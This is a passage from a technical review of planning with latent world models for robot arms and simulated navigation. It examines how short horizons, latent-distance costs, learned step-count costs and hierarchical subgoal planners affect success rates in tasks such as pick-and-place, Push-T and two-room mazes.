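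Terver and colleagues found that the standard pick-and-place tasks in Robocasa, a simulated kitchen, also needed longer horizons than their planning procedure could handle. So they defined easier tasks in which the arm and the object start closer to the target, and scored separate stages, such as reaching the object or placing one that the arm had already lifted.

### One photograph of a grasp

The most informative test restored part of the help, in the form of a photograph of the gripper at the grasping point. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* describes preparing one by hand for each of the ten pick-and-place pairs and each object. With these photographs, the flat planner's success rate rose from zero to 80%, as mentioned earlier, for both the cup and the box, over 50 runs each.

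The result shows that the model's predictions are good enough for each half of the task. It also rules out two simpler explanations for the zeros, that the camera was in an unusable position or that the gripper could not hold one or both of the objects. Octo received the same images and reached only 20% with the cup and 10% with the box, so the images did not make the task easy for every controller.

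Terver and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion using a different approach. They found that a model can accurately predict the results of a long series of actions and still fail at planning.

The remaining 20% failure rate probably has another cause, because the hierarchical planner also succeeded only 80% of the time with the hand-made images. Without them, it failed every time on the same two of the ten pairs, with both the cup and the box. If the flat planner also always failed on those two pairs, they would account for the entire shortfall, but the paper doesn't break down the manual test by pair.

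The test doesn't show whether the horizon, the search or the distance measure was at fault, or whether the flat planner could work out a grasp unaided. The final image shows where the object should end up, while the extra image shows exactly how the gripper should hold it. A person supplied the extra image and the order of the stages, and the 80% reflects both. The test covered only pick-and-place. The same diagnosis is plausible for the five drawer tasks that always failed, but nobody has checked it by giving the planner an image of the gripper at the handle.

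Some of the failures on pick-and-place could be due to an error in V-JEPA 2-AC's training. Terver and colleagues found the error in the code behind the original results, in the part that trains the model to predict two steps in a row. The code compared the second prediction with the camera frame from one step too early, which in effect taught the model to repeat its first prediction. When they corrected this and retrained the model, its planned movements matched recorded ones much better. The original tests looked only one step ahead, so they relied little on the faulty second step. The later tests looked six steps ahead with a newly trained model, and *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* doesn't mention the error. If the new model inherited it, its predictions beyond the first step could be poor.

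### What the machines did when they failed

There is much less evidence that these planners stall than that they fail. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, the flat planner failed in 125 of the 135 real-arm runs with only the final goal image. The paper attributes the pick-and-place failures to greedy shortcuts but doesn't describe where the arm went in any of them. The arm may have stood still, moved back and forth, or moved its empty gripper to the cup's destination. For the mazes, the paper shows some of the flat planner's paths and comments that the planner often struggles with the complexity of the search.

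Terver and colleagues give more detail, mostly from simulations and often about a single episode. Their examples include all three outcomes described in the previous section.

Some of the agents got stuck against an obstacle. In one Metaworld episode, an arm stayed pressed against a wall. Its planner used a search method from the Nevergrad library that explored more widely and settled more slowly than CEM. When CEM planned the same episode, the arm came close to the goal but was too imprecise to reach it. In Wall, agents planning with gradient descent typically failed in one of two ways. Some went into the wall without passing through the door. Terver and colleagues call this a classical failure for CEM and Nevergrad as well, so better search methods reduce it without removing it. Others started near the border of the image and moved to the border, which was a local minimum of the cost.

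In most of the failed Metaworld episodes, the arm reached the goal position quickly and then oscillated around it. No other outcome's frequency is reported. This oscillation differs from the trap that makes pick-and-place fail, because the arm had already reached the goal position. Success improved when the planner also received a reading of the arm's own position, which suggests that the images alone didn't locate the arm precisely enough. Dithering may also have contributed, since the planner looked six steps ahead but executed only three before planning again.

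The clearest example of a planner finishing the wrong job comes from a task in which an arm has to move an object from one bin to another. The arm travelled to the target without the object. The decoded predictions show that the plan included picking the object up, but the world model wrongly predicted that the grasp would succeed. A longer horizon wouldn't have corrected this error, even though the resulting behaviour would look exactly like a greedy shortcut to an observer.

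Other failures fit none of the three outcomes. When the task in Robocasa was to reach an object, one model always predicted that the arm would be further left than it was. V-JEPA 2-AC reached only 16% of its goals on this task, compared with 100% on the real arms, even though neither test required a detour. In Push-T, a pusher that is slightly out of position misses the block.

A failing planner can also make large movements. Terver and colleagues compared two ways of feeding actions into the world model for Wall. Both models predicted equally well, but the planner occasionally chose very large movements with the one that takes each action as a separate item alongside the image, as V-JEPA 2-AC does. With the other model, it consistently chose moderate movements. The agent was simulated and moved on a flat surface, and the limit on movement size in V-JEPA 2-AC's own tests would have ruled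 out the largest movements.

Some short-horizon planners get stuck at walls, and many simulated arms hover around a goal they have nearly reached. These cases don't establish that short-horizon planners stall in general. For the task that matters most here, fetching a cup without intermediate images, the published results show that the cup didn't arrive, but not whether the arm stayed still.

Success rates can hide physical damage as well. In the drawer tests for *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, the robot broke the drawer while Octo was controlling it, so the researchers couldn't run the same tests with two other controllers. Octo imitates recorded movements and doesn't search for a plan, so the accident isn't evidence about short horizons. But Octo's score on the drawer tests is an unremarkable 43%, and the paper mentions the broken drawer only to explain the missing results.

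## Do longer horizons or better distance measures remove the limit?

If short sight were the only thing wrong with these planners, looking all the way to the goal would fix them. In Push-T, the flat planner in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* already did that. The paper's appendix gives these settings for its flat planners:

| Task | Planning horizon (model steps) | Environment steps covered | Environment steps allowed per attempt | Candidates per round |
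|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, goal 25 steps away | 5 | 25 | 50 | 300 |
| Push-T, goal 50 steps away | 10 | 50 | 100 | 1,200 |
| Push-T, goal 75 steps away | 15 | 75 | 125 | 1,000 |
| Maze, goal 5–8 cells away | 150 | 150 | 500 | 125 |
| Maze, goal 9–12 cells away | 200 | 200 | 500 | 250 |
| Maze, goal 13–16 cells away | 250 | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| Pick and place, real arm | 6 | 6 arm movements | no figure | 2,400 |

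Each Push-T problem comes from a recording, so the recorded actions are a plan that works. For goals 75 steps away, that plan fits the horizon exactly. The planner still succeeded in only 17% of trials, although it could make five plans per attempt, the first three with the full horizon. These failures must come from the search, the predictions or the distance measure rather than from a short horizon.

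For the arm, however, a short horizon is a plausible reason for the 0% success rate. Assran and colleagues' timetable allowed four movements for the grasp and ten for carrying the object. If the arm moved at a similar pace in the later tests, a plan of six movements would end soon after the grasp, with the cup barely closer to its destination, and would reduce the latent distance little or not at all. But the paper lists only one horizon for the arm, and a misleading distance measure or a poor search could have produced the same result.

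The mazes are an intermediate case. A horizon of 250 steps covers half an attempt, which may be too short for the most roundabout routes. But the researchers tried horizons of up to 275 steps, so if they kept the best setting, extending the horizon from 250 to 275 steps did not improve the results.

### Longer plans are harder to find and to predict

Even if the planner only had to choose the sign of each of the 150 numbers in its longest Push-T plans, there would be $2^{150}\approx1.4\times10^{45}$ combinations, compared with $2^{50}\approx1.1\times10^{15}$ for a goal 25 steps away. CEM adjusts each number separately, so it doesn't have to try them all. But its sample grew much more slowly than the number of possible plans, from 9,000 candidates per decision for the nearest goals to 20,000 for the most distant.

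Predictions also get worse as plans get longer. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Parallel Predictive World Models for Accurate and Efficient Long-Horizon Planning* for LeWorldModel, a small latent world model that learns its own encoder and summarises each image in 192 numbers. In Push-T, its mean squared prediction error was 0.031 over the first five model steps and 0.185 over the first fifteen, about six times as much.

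Searching harder doesn't reliably compensate, because the search can find errors in the model as well as good plans. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) took released versions of DINO-WM and LeWorldModel, stopped CEM after each of its 30 rounds and executed the current plan in the simulator. On some problems, an early round produced a plan that worked, but later rounds replaced it with one that had a better predicted score and failed. The same happened with MPPI, a search method that averages all the sampled plans, giving better ones more weight. None of the scores tested reliably distinguished the failing plans from the successful ones.

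Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, found a similar effect with gradient descent in a maze that a simulated four-legged robot has to cross. Over the first ten adjustments to a plan, the distance between the state the plan actually reached and its target fell from 25.3 to 23.0, but after 90 adjustments it was 23.4. The predicted distance kept falling, and the gap between prediction and reality nearly doubled. The model picked the best of eight plans 27.0% of the time when the plans came from recordings, but 12.0% of the time, slightly less than chance, when this search produced them. The model could still compare ordinary plans, but the search had moved on to plans where the model's errors decided the ranking. Longer plans probably make the problem worse, because they contain more numbers to adjust and more predictions to exploit.

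A high success rate can hide this weakness. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) executed the candidate plans that planners had considered when using DINO-WM and a related model. In a simulated maze, planning succeeded in 91% of episodes, yet the candidate with the best score at the end of a search was no more likely to succeed than a random one. The planner often passed over a successful plan it had already sampled, but a wide search and frequent replanning helped it succeed anyway.

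A larger network didn't help either. Success in Push-T fell when the flat model more than doubled in size, and *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* also found a decline in the mazes, where a model with about three times as many parameters scored 82% instead of 85% at the middle distance and 59% instead of 63% at the longest. Only the 20-point drop in Push-T, for goals 50 steps away, is large enough to mean much by itself. Still, if too few parameters had been the problem, the larger models would have done better somewhere. A two-level planner of about the same total size did much better than either flat Push-T model. The comparison doesn't show whether the larger networks predicted more accurately. They may have fitted the 18,500 training recordings more closely without getting better at predicting the outcomes of the unusual plans that a search tries.

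### Methods built for long plans

Researchers have tried to make long plans easier to optimise. Ordinary gradient descent has to work out how the first action affects the last state, and that influence passes through every prediction in between. Over many steps it can vanish, explode or point in a useless direction. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) breaks this chain with a planner called GRASP. It treats the intermediate states as quantities to be adjusted along with the actions, and penalises any mismatch between neighbouring states. In its simplest form, a method of this type minimises

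$$\lVert z_T-z_g\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert z_t-F(z_{t-1},a_t)\rVert^2,$$

where $z_0$ is the current latent state, $F$ is the world model and $\lambda$ sets how heavily mismatches count. A guessed state can start on the far side of a wall before any action leads there, and the optimiser then tries to make the rest of the route consistent with it. All the terms in the sum can be computed at the same time. GRASP also adds random noise to the states so that the plan is less likely to settle in a local minimum. Gradients with respect to the states are unreliable in large visual models, so it uses only gradients with respect to the actions. Its developers report higher success rates than CEM and ordinary gradient descent on long tasks, and shorter planning times.

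An independent test went less well. Feng and colleagues ran GRASP and CEM with LeWorldModel on four simulated tasks. The agent carried out each 50-action plan without new observations, and they counted how often it was at the goal when the plan ended.

| Task | CEM | GRASP |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 28% | 0.3% |
| TwoRoom (two rooms joined by a doorway) | 50% | 5% |
| Moving a cube with a robot arm | 29% | 22% |
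| Reacher (a simulated reaching task) | 64% | 11% |

In Reacher, GRASP brought the agent to the goal at some point in 81% of attempts, slightly more often than CEM, but the agent rarely stayed there. GRASP might do better with other settings or with regular replanning, and Feng and colleagues were promoting their own method. But GRASP's advantage over CEM doesn't carry over to every model and task.

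Their own method changes the predictions by using a parallel version of the world model, which predicts ten model steps in a single pass. Each predicted state depends on the current state and all the actions before it. The network exchanges information between future steps internally, but within those ten steps it never uses a finished prediction as input for the next one. This removes one way for errors to accumulate. Planning is also faster, with a CEM plan of ten model steps taking 0.37 seconds on average instead of 1.24.

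The parallel version reduced prediction error in Push-T with both models. With DINO-WM, the error fell by 19% over five steps and by 36% over twenty. With LeWorldModel, it halved over the ten steps that the planner used.

However, this barely helped the planner in Push-T, where success at the end of the plan rose from 27.7% to 29.3% over 300 attempts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In TwoRoom, the error fell by more than half and success rose from 50% to 55%. In Reacher, success rose from 64% to 97%. Prediction error was therefore a serious obstacle in Reacher but apparently a minor one in Push-T and TwoRoom.

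Feng and colleagues then let the planner take a new observation and replan after every five actions. Success in Push-T rose from 29% to 49%, so the lack of corrections during execution had been a large part of the problem there. In TwoRoom, success stayed at 55%. If neither better predictions nor new observations help there, the remaining possible causes are the search and the distance that the planner minimises.

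### With the right cost, one step is enough

The planning horizon matters because the cost is misleading. If the cost were the true number of steps to the goal, a planner would only need to look one step ahead. This follows from the *Bellman equation*, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it.

Let $d(x)$ be the smallest number of steps from state $x$ to the goal, and let $f(x,a)$ be the state that action $a$ leads to. At the goal, $d=0$. From any other state, the agent has to take one step and then continue along the shortest route from wherever that step has led:

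$$d(x)=1+\min_a d\bigl(f(x,a)\bigr).$$

Rearranging gives $\min_a d(f(x,a))=d(x)-1$. So if the goal can be reached, some action leads to a state exactly one step closer, and no action does better. A planner with a horizon of 1 that minimises $d$ picks such an action at each state, so it reaches the goal after $d(x)$ decisions.

This is why the grid agent needs only one step of look-ahead when it scores cells by their true number of steps to the goal. From (1,0), moving up or down cuts the count from nine to eight, while every other choice leaves it at nine or raises it to ten.

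The detour still has to be worked out, but this can happen before the agent acts. One way is to set $d=0$ at the goal and infinity everywhere else, and then apply the equation to every cell repeatedly. After the first pass, the cells one step from the goal have the value 1, and after the second, the cells two steps away have the value 2. The starting cell gets its value of 9 on the ninth pass. The planner then needs only one step of look-ahead because the results of those nine passes are already stored in the cost.

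The number of imagined steps is therefore a poor measure of how far-sighted a planner's behaviour is. A planner with a horizon of 1 takes the detour if it has a good cost function, while one that uses straight-line distance stays where it is even with a horizon of 5.

The planner can still choose a best action using an inexact estimate of $d$, as long as the error is always less than half a step. An action on a shortest route leads to a state whose true value is $d(x)-1$, while any other action leads to a state whose true value is at least $d(x)$. These values differ by at least one step, so errors that small can't reverse their order.

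A planner with a longer horizon can tolerate larger errors in its distance estimate. If the goal is at least $T$ steps away, some plan of $T$ steps ends at a true distance of $d(x)-T$. If the estimate is always wrong by less than $T/2$, that plan scores below $d(x)-T/2$. The plan the planner chooses must score at least as low, and its score is also wrong by less than $T/2$, so it ends at a true distance below $d(x)$. A planner that predicts correctly, finds the best-scoring plan and executes all of it will therefore always end up closer to the goal. With a horizon of 6, the estimate can be wrong by almost three steps. Developers can therefore make up for a short horizon or a poor distance estimate by improving the other.

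### Learning the number of steps from recordings

Nobody can list every state of a kitchen and apply the Bellman equation to each. The step count has to be learned from recordings, which contain mistakes and detours. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* does this while training the encoder. For a recorded step from state $s$ to state $s'$ and a goal $g$ that the agent hasn't reached, it compares the latent distance $D(s,g)$ with the distance that the Bellman equation would give if the recorded step were the best one:

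$$\delta=D(s,g)-\bigl(1+\gamma\,D(s',g)\bigr).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. If $\delta$ is positive, the recording contains a shorter route than the current distance implies, and the training penalty $\tau\delta^2$ is large because $\tau$ is close to 1. If $\delta$ is negative, the recorded step was probably a poor move, and the penalty is only $(1-\tau)\delta^2$. The encoder therefore learns mostly from the good steps in the recordings. This weighting replaces the minimum over actions in the Bellman equation.

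The best version also let the distance from one state to another differ from the distance back. In a two-room task with small movements, it reached 71% of its goals, compared with 55% for the best conventionally trained model. The scores were 96% and 89% with larger movements, and 63% and 54% in new mazes. The small-movement gain, measured on 200 problems, is convincing. The maze gain amounts to about seven of 80 problems and could be luck, especially since the version with an ordinary symmetric distance scored only 49% there. Also training the encoder to make its states predictable lowered the best version's scores in all three tests, so a representation that is good for prediction isn't necessarily good for planning.

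Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics*, ran a cleaner test because they changed only how plans were scored. They kept a trained LeWorldModel fixed and trained a small separate network to estimate the number of steps between two states, using 100,000 pairs of states, each pair from a single recorded episode. CEM then scored the last predicted state of each plan with this estimate instead of latent distance.

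They tested both distance measures in TwoRoom on 100 problems with the start and goal far apart, and repeated the test with three trained models. The horizon stayed at 25 environment steps throughout. The planner reached 7.0% of the goals with latent distance and 96.7% with the learned step count, even with every test episode removed from the training pairs. A network trained on the same pairs with shuffled step counts reached no goals, so the gain came from what the network had learned about time. Searching more than six times as many candidates with latent distance reached 2.5%.

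The original failures had little to do with the wall. Even when the start and goal were in the same room, the planner with latent distance reached only 10% of its goals. The agent got stuck at the wall in only 10% of all attempts, while it ended up in the wrong room in 45%.

Li and colleagues also found why latent distance did so badly. The agent's position could be read from the latent state to within about two pixels, but the directions that encode position made up less than 1% of the squared distance between predicted states and the goal. The rest was irrelevant to the task and obscured the difference between good and bad plans. On a related set of problems, the planner succeeded in 91% of attempts when it used only the part of the distance that encodes position, and in 2% when it used only the rest.

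The range of the training pairs also mattered. When Li and colleagues trained the small network only on pairs of states up to 50 steps apart, success on that related set was 37%, compared with 98% when they used pairs from whole episodes. A cost function trained only on short separations can't rank distant states.

A second study of TwoRoom, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026), also traced the failures to latent distance. It used a reproduction of LeWorldModel that reached 94% of goals 25 recorded steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Latent distance rose with true distance up to about 80 units, stayed flat, and then fell beyond about 120, so moving away from a distant goal could lower the cost. Consistent with this, the agent finished farther from the goal than it had started in 26 of the 37 failures. Prediction error was not the cause, since even at 75 steps it was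 only 19% of the error made by assuming that nothing moves, and the planner used predictions at most 25 steps ahead.

Singh then replaced the cost without retraining the model. One replacement decoded the agent's position from the latent state and measured the straight-line distance to the goal. The other was a learned step count much like Li and colleagues'. The table shows the share of goals reached at 100 recorded steps.

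| Cost | Reproduced model | Original released model |
|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | 26% | 14% |
| Decoded position | 88% | 70% |
| Learned step count | 98% | 34% |

On the reproduced model, the learned step count did best, although it predicted straight-line distance less accurately than the decoded position did. For two states the same straight-line distance apart, it gave a value about 24% higher if they were on opposite sides of the wall. On the original model, the learned step count did much worse. That model's predicted states drifted further from the states that the encoder produces for real images, and the small network that estimates the step count was unreliable on such inputs. Including predicted states in the training pairs reduced this error, and the 34% figure already reflects that correction.

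Singh's explanation slightly overstates one point. The study compared four trained models and reports that success on distant goals follows the quality of the distance measure exactly and runs inversely to prediction accuracy. Its figures support the first claim but not the second. The most accurate model reached 26% of the distant goals, and one with three and a half times its error reached only 14%. Each model was trained only once, and several training settings differed between the models. But *VPFlow* (2026) supports the weaker claim that accurate state prediction isn't strictly necessary. In a visual maze task, its planner, which relies on predicted values, reached goals although its predicted latent states were further from the real ones than those of a model trained to predict states.

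The two TwoRoom studies show that a better cost function can replace a longer horizon, though over a modest range. A goal 100 steps away in a recording may have a much shorter route, because the recorded agent wandered. With the learned cost function, Singh's agent typically arrived after 24 to 49 steps, and Li and colleagues allowed only 50. Since the horizon was 25 steps, most successful attempts needed no more than two plans. Neither study shows that a better cost function can replace a horizon hundreds of steps long.

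A learned cost also depends on what the recordings contain. Li and colleagues' planner reached none of its goals when the training pairs rarely included the doorway, but all of them after they added more examples of agents passing through. It partly coped with a door in a new position along the same wall but failed when they turned the wall by 90 degrees. In Push-T, they trained the cost on the true positions of the pusher and the block and combined it with latent distance. Success rose from 40% to 53% for goals 50 steps away and from 16% to 22% for those 75 steps away. The new cost ranked the plans much better than these gains suggest, so pushing a block must involve other difficulties, such as predicting contact and recovering after a bad push.

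### Acting without imagining anything

If the cost can contain the foresight, a network that outputs actions directly can too. Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Latent Geometry Beyond Search*, trained such a network on top of LeWorldModel's encoder. Given two moments up to 50 steps apart in a recording, the network learned to output the first action the recorded agent had taken between them. When running, it receives the current latent state, the goal's latent state and the number of steps left, and outputs the next action. It samples no candidates and predicts no future states, so its planning horizon is zero.

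On 200 problems per task, it matched or beat CEM on every task: 100% against 84% in TwoRoom, 99.7% against 70% in Reacher, 99% against 67% in moving a cube, and 84% against 83% in Push-T. Each decision took less than a hundredth of the time CEM took.

Part of this advantage comes from feedback rather than foresight. The network received a new image after each of the 50 actions in an attempt, whereas CEM carried out 25 actions before receiving another. The tasks were also fairly direct. In a separate test with goals 25 steps away, the latent distance fell at every step in 92% of the network's TwoRoom episodes and in all of its Push-T episodes. A controller that does well on such goals may still fail at a task like fetching a cup, in which the distance has to rise first.

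The controller's ability to reach distant goals also came from the recordings. When Nguyen and colleagues trained it only on moments up to five steps apart, success in Push-T fell from 85% to 47%. With the full training range, it reached 94% of Push-T goals five steps away and 70% of those 50 steps away. An earlier version drew a straight line in latent space from the start to the goal and tried to decode the actions along it. It could identify the action between two neighbouring recorded states almost perfectly but planned poorly, probably because a straight line between two distant latent states doesn't correspond to anything the agent can do.

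### Where a single number falls short

Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, tested how much a better cost can help models like LeWorldModel. They first changed when the planner scores its plans. A planner that looks $H$ steps ahead but replans after $K$ steps scores each plan by a state it never reaches, which also makes dithering possible. Scoring the predicted state at step $K$ instead fixed the failures on Push-T and TwoRoom. This makes every later action irrelevant, so it amounts to shortening the horizon to $K$, and the planner did better on these two tasks by looking less far ahead. Adding up the cost over all the predicted steps helped on a wider set of standard tasks.

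The repair failed on TwoRoom Far Door, a deceptive navigation task. Planners that scored progress as a single number, including those that used learned values, reached at most 26.5% of the goals. A planner that was given intermediate waypoints and used a local controller to move between them reached 78.8% to 92.7%.

This doesn't contradict the Bellman equation. The exact number of steps to the goal would have been a sufficient cost on this task too, so the 26.5% shows how far the tested costs fell short of it. Li and colleagues' 96.7% shows that a learned cost can come close when its recordings cover the layout well. But a cost for a distant goal has to rank states correctly all the way there, while a waypoint only requires a good ranking of nearby states, where latent and learned distances are both more reliable. Choosing the waypoints didn't require a sophisticated method, since retrieving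 a nearest match remained a strong competitor. The comparison changed both the controller and the target, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from each.

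## Do subgoals and hierarchical planning remove the limit?

A person or a program must choose the waypoints, and this is most of the difficulty when the task is given as a single photograph. In a *hierarchical planner*, an upper level chooses them by planning over long spans in little detail, then passes them as *subgoals* to a lower level that finds the actions.

Subgoals and hierarchical planning predate DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC. In *Hierarchical Foresight*, first released in 2019, Suraj Nair and Chelsea Finn generated intermediate images to break long tasks into shorter ones for a planner that predicted video. Yann LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed a stack of predictive models whose upper layers look further ahead and ignore detail. DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC amount to the bottom layer of such a stack. Both papers describe the short horizon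 as a limitation to overcome and name hierarchy as a direction for future work.

### Two world models and a code for actions

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, the source of many of the flat results above, mainly contributes a two-level planner called HWM. The lower level is an ordinary world model that predicts the result of one action at a time. The upper level is a second world model that predicts across longer spans. Both work in the same latent space, so the lower level's search can use a state predicted by the upper model as its target in place of the goal photograph.

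If the upper level had to choose every action, it would face the same enormous search as a flat planner. A third network, the *action encoder*, therefore compresses a run of actions into a short list of numbers, which the paper calls a macro-action. Macro-actions have four numbers for the real arm and eight for the mazes. To train the arm's upper level, the researchers took segments of up to four seconds from robot recordings and picked the start, the end and a random moment in between. The action encoder turned the actions between each pair of neighbouring moments into a macro-action, and the upper model learned to predict the latent state at the next moment from the current state and the macro-action. Nobody had to label the segments or decide what a macro-action should stand for.

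A decision begins at the upper level. CEM searches for the sequence of $H$ codes whose final predicted state best matches the goal photograph:

$$\mathcal{E}_2(l_1,\dots,l_H)=\lVert z_g-F^{(2)}(l_1,\dots,l_H;z_1)\rVert_1$$

Here $z_1$ is the current latent state, and $F^{(2)}$ gives the upper model's prediction after the last code. The best sequence passes through other predicted states on its way there. The first of them, $\tilde z_1$, becomes the subgoal, and a second search looks for $h$ ordinary actions that lead to it:

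$$\mathcal{E}_1(a_1,\dots,a_h)=\lVert \tilde z_1-F^{(1)}(a_1,\dots,a_h;z_1)\rVert_1$$

The arm executes one action, the camera takes a new image, and both levels plan again. On the real arm, $H$ and $h$ are both 2, so neither level predicts more than two steps ahead, while the flat planner predicts six. With the paper's settings, the two levels together make 98,000 single-step predictions per decision and the flat planner makes 216,000.

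Both formulas still measure latent distance, and neither contains information about detours. The upper level can get past the trap because its steps are longer. In training, two consecutive codes covered up to four seconds of recorded motion. The pick-and-place timetable that Assran and colleagues used has 18 movements, or 4.5 seconds at the frame rate of their training clips. A plan of two codes can therefore end with the cup at or near its destination, where the latent distance is low again.

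The grid with the wall shows how much the codes simplify the search. Suppose each code stands for the cell where the agent ends up after three moves. There are at most 25 such cells, so two codes allow at most 625 plans, compared with 15,625 sequences of six single moves. Two of these plans lead past the wall to a better score, and 800 random draws include at least one of them 92% of the time or more, compared with 10% without the codes. The first subgoal is (1,3) or its mirror image, which the lower level can reach with a horizon of 1 because every step brings the agent closer.

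Longer codes could bring the trap back. If each code covered six moves, the upper level could propose (3,2) as the first subgoal. That cell lies on a good route, but a lower level with a horizon of 1 would move up to (1,2) and stop there, because another step up would increase its distance to the subgoal from 2 to 2.24.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* reports a similar effect when the codes contain more numbers. With fewer than four, the upper level failed to produce valid plans for the arm. With four or more it usually succeeded, but as the codes grew, its subgoals became harder to reach because some of them also required a detour. Codes of four numbers worked best. They can describe a useful route but are too small to describe a complicated one, so the upper level tends to propose subgoals that HWM's lower level can reach even though it is as greedy as before.

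The evidence for this explanation comes from offline tests, which compared the direction of each planned movement with the direct movement to a hand-made grasping point. The researchers did not run the arm with every code size. They describe the offline test as a quick way to try models and settings, and they used the same ten start–goal pairs for it as in the arm tests. If they chose the final settings this way, the arm's results may be somewhat better than they would be on new pairs.

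Performance also depends on what the codes contain. When the researchers replaced the learned codes in the mazes with the raw actions strung together, success fell from 95% to 52% at the middle distance and from 83% to 37% at the longest. Both scores are below the flat planner's 84% and 44% at those distances. For the arm, describing each run by the gripper's net displacement produced plans less like an expert's. The paper suggests that a single displacement does not capture a detour, since a movement out and back adds up to almost nothing.

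### What the second level added

The lower-level model had the same architecture and training data as the flat planner's model. It was therefore no better at predicting the result of an individual movement, so the gains come from adding the higher-level model and dividing the search.

| Task | Flat planner | Hierarchical planner |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, cup | 0% | 70% |
| Pick and place, box | 0% | 60% |
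| Opening or closing a drawer | 30% | 70% |
| Push-T, 25, 50 and 75 steps away | 84%, 55%, 17% | 89%, 78%, 61% |
| New mazes, 5–8, 9–12 and 13–16 cells away | 100%, 84%, 44% | 100%, 95%, 83% |

With the cup, the arm succeeded in every run on six of the ten start–goal pairs, in four of five runs on a seventh, and in one of five on an eighth. It solved five of the seven drawer tasks, including three of the five on which the flat planner had always failed. These are the first results in this line of work in which a real arm fetched an object from a single goal photograph. When a person supplied a photograph of the grasp as a subgoal, success rose to 80% with either planner, so the upper level's own subgoals provided most of that improvement for the cup and three quarters of it for the box. The paper attributes the remaining failures mainly to imprecise perception, such as errors in depth, and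 to near misses. It adds that coarse subgoals may lack details the lower level needs.

The hierarchical planner also needed less computation to reach a given success rate. The paper reports a reduction by a factor of up to three overall, but four in its discussion of the mazes. In the most distant mazes, the planner's success rate rose from 50% to 78% when each upper-level step covered twelve time steps instead of six. The paper calls the method robust to the choice of time span, but at 50% it did only about as well as the flat planner, which scored 44% or 63% depending on which of the paper's figures one uses.

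### When a second level made planning worse

Adding a hierarchy doesn't automatically help. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) froze a trained LeWorldModel and added an upper level modelled on HWM, with codes of 32 numbers. The table gives their results for Push-T, averaged over three seeds with 50 episodes per run.

| Goal distance | Flat planner | Two levels, free search | Two levels, restricted search | Restricted search, fixed list of subgoals |
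|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 94.0% | 89.3% | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| 50 steps | 52.7% | 38.7% | 48.7% | 64.0% |
| 75 steps | 18.0% | 15.3% | 32.7% | 22.0% |

With a free search over codes, the two-level planner did worse than the flat one at every distance. In a second task, moving a cube with a simulated arm, the two-level planner did as well or better. The scores were 70.7% against 65.3% at 25 steps, 52.0% for both at 50, and 66.7% against 53.3% at 75. This task was a weaker test of long-range planning, because the flat planner did no worse at 75 steps than at 50.

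To find the cause in Push-T, Caselli and colleagues replaced the upper level's subgoals with future states from the recordings. Success at 50 steps rose to 73%, so the frozen lower level could follow good subgoals. When they fed the upper model codes for recorded actions, its prediction error was 0.081 at the first subgoal and 0.216 at the second. When CEM chose the codes, the error was 0.347 at the first and only 0.011 at the second. CEM had found codes that the upper model predicted would lead almost exactly to the goal, but through an intermediate state far from the recorded one. The lower level receives only the first subgoal, so the low error at the second did not help it.

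When the researchers turned these subgoals back into images, the images were diffuse and didn't match configurations the pusher and block could reach. This counts against the possibility that the subgoals belong to a different valid route. The search exploits errors in the upper-level model, which is the same weakness that *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* found in flat planners. The upper model is trained only on codes for recorded actions, while CEM can try any list of 32 numbers.

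Caselli and colleagues restored much of the benefit at longer distances by keeping the search close to recorded behaviour. They built a bank of code sequences from the training recordings and let CEM search only for small variations on them. For goals 50 steps away, the planner also had to choose a list of subgoals at the start and follow it to the end, which brought success to 64.0%, 11.3 points above the flat planner. At 75 steps, replanning the subgoals along the way worked better, with a gain of 14.7 points. A fixed list probably fails at that distance because the planner cannot correct a bad subgoal after it has started.

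HWM already used a milder form of this remedy. It limited each number in a code to the middle 96% of the values seen in training. This rules out extreme values but still allows combinations of values that never occurred together in training. The bank of recorded codes makes such combinations much less likely. Shorter codes didn't help LeWorldModel. With evenly spaced subgoals, its success rate was 42% at 50 steps and 20% at 75, whether the codes had 32 numbers or eight. A fixed vocabulary of 128 codes raised success at 75 steps from 20% to 34% but didn't help at 50.

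Caselli and colleagues caution against reading their result as a general limit of hierarchy, since their system has 30.5 million parameters and HWM's Push-T models have about three times as many. HWM's flat baseline may have used too long a horizon. For Push-T goals 75 steps away, it looked 15 model steps ahead, and HWM's researchers don't list other horizons among the settings they tried. In Caselli and colleagues' tests at that distance, the flat LeWorldModel planner did best with a horizon of five model steps, reaching 18.0% of its goals, compared with 10.7% with ten and 3.3% with fifteen. If DINO-WM behaves the same way, a shorter horizon would have raised HWM's flat score of 17%, though probably nowhere near the hierarchical planner's 61%.

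### A separate latent space for each level

Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result from LeWorldModel in *H-JEPA*. They trained hierarchies from scratch, including a version with a single latent space for all levels, as in HWM. On average, that version beat the flat planner in all four simulated environments, including Push-T. They trained all the levels together and planned with gradient descent, so the difference has several possible explanations. Joint training alone may not be enough, because Caselli and colleagues also tried it and measured no improvement.

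In H-JEPA, each level has its own latent space. The second level's encoder takes the first level's latent state as input, and each step at an upper level covers twice as much time as one at the level below. Because each level learns to predict its own future states, the upper levels tend to drop details that change too fast to predict over a long span. In Visual AntMaze, where a four-legged robot crosses a maze, the position of the robot's legs becomes hard to recover from the upper levels, while its location remains easy to recover.

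This changes what the lower level has to match. Its predicted state passes through the upper level's encoder before the planner compares it with the subgoal:

$$\bigl\lVert E^{(2)}\bigl(\hat z^{(1)}\bigr)-\hat z^{(2)}_1\bigr\rVert_2^2$$

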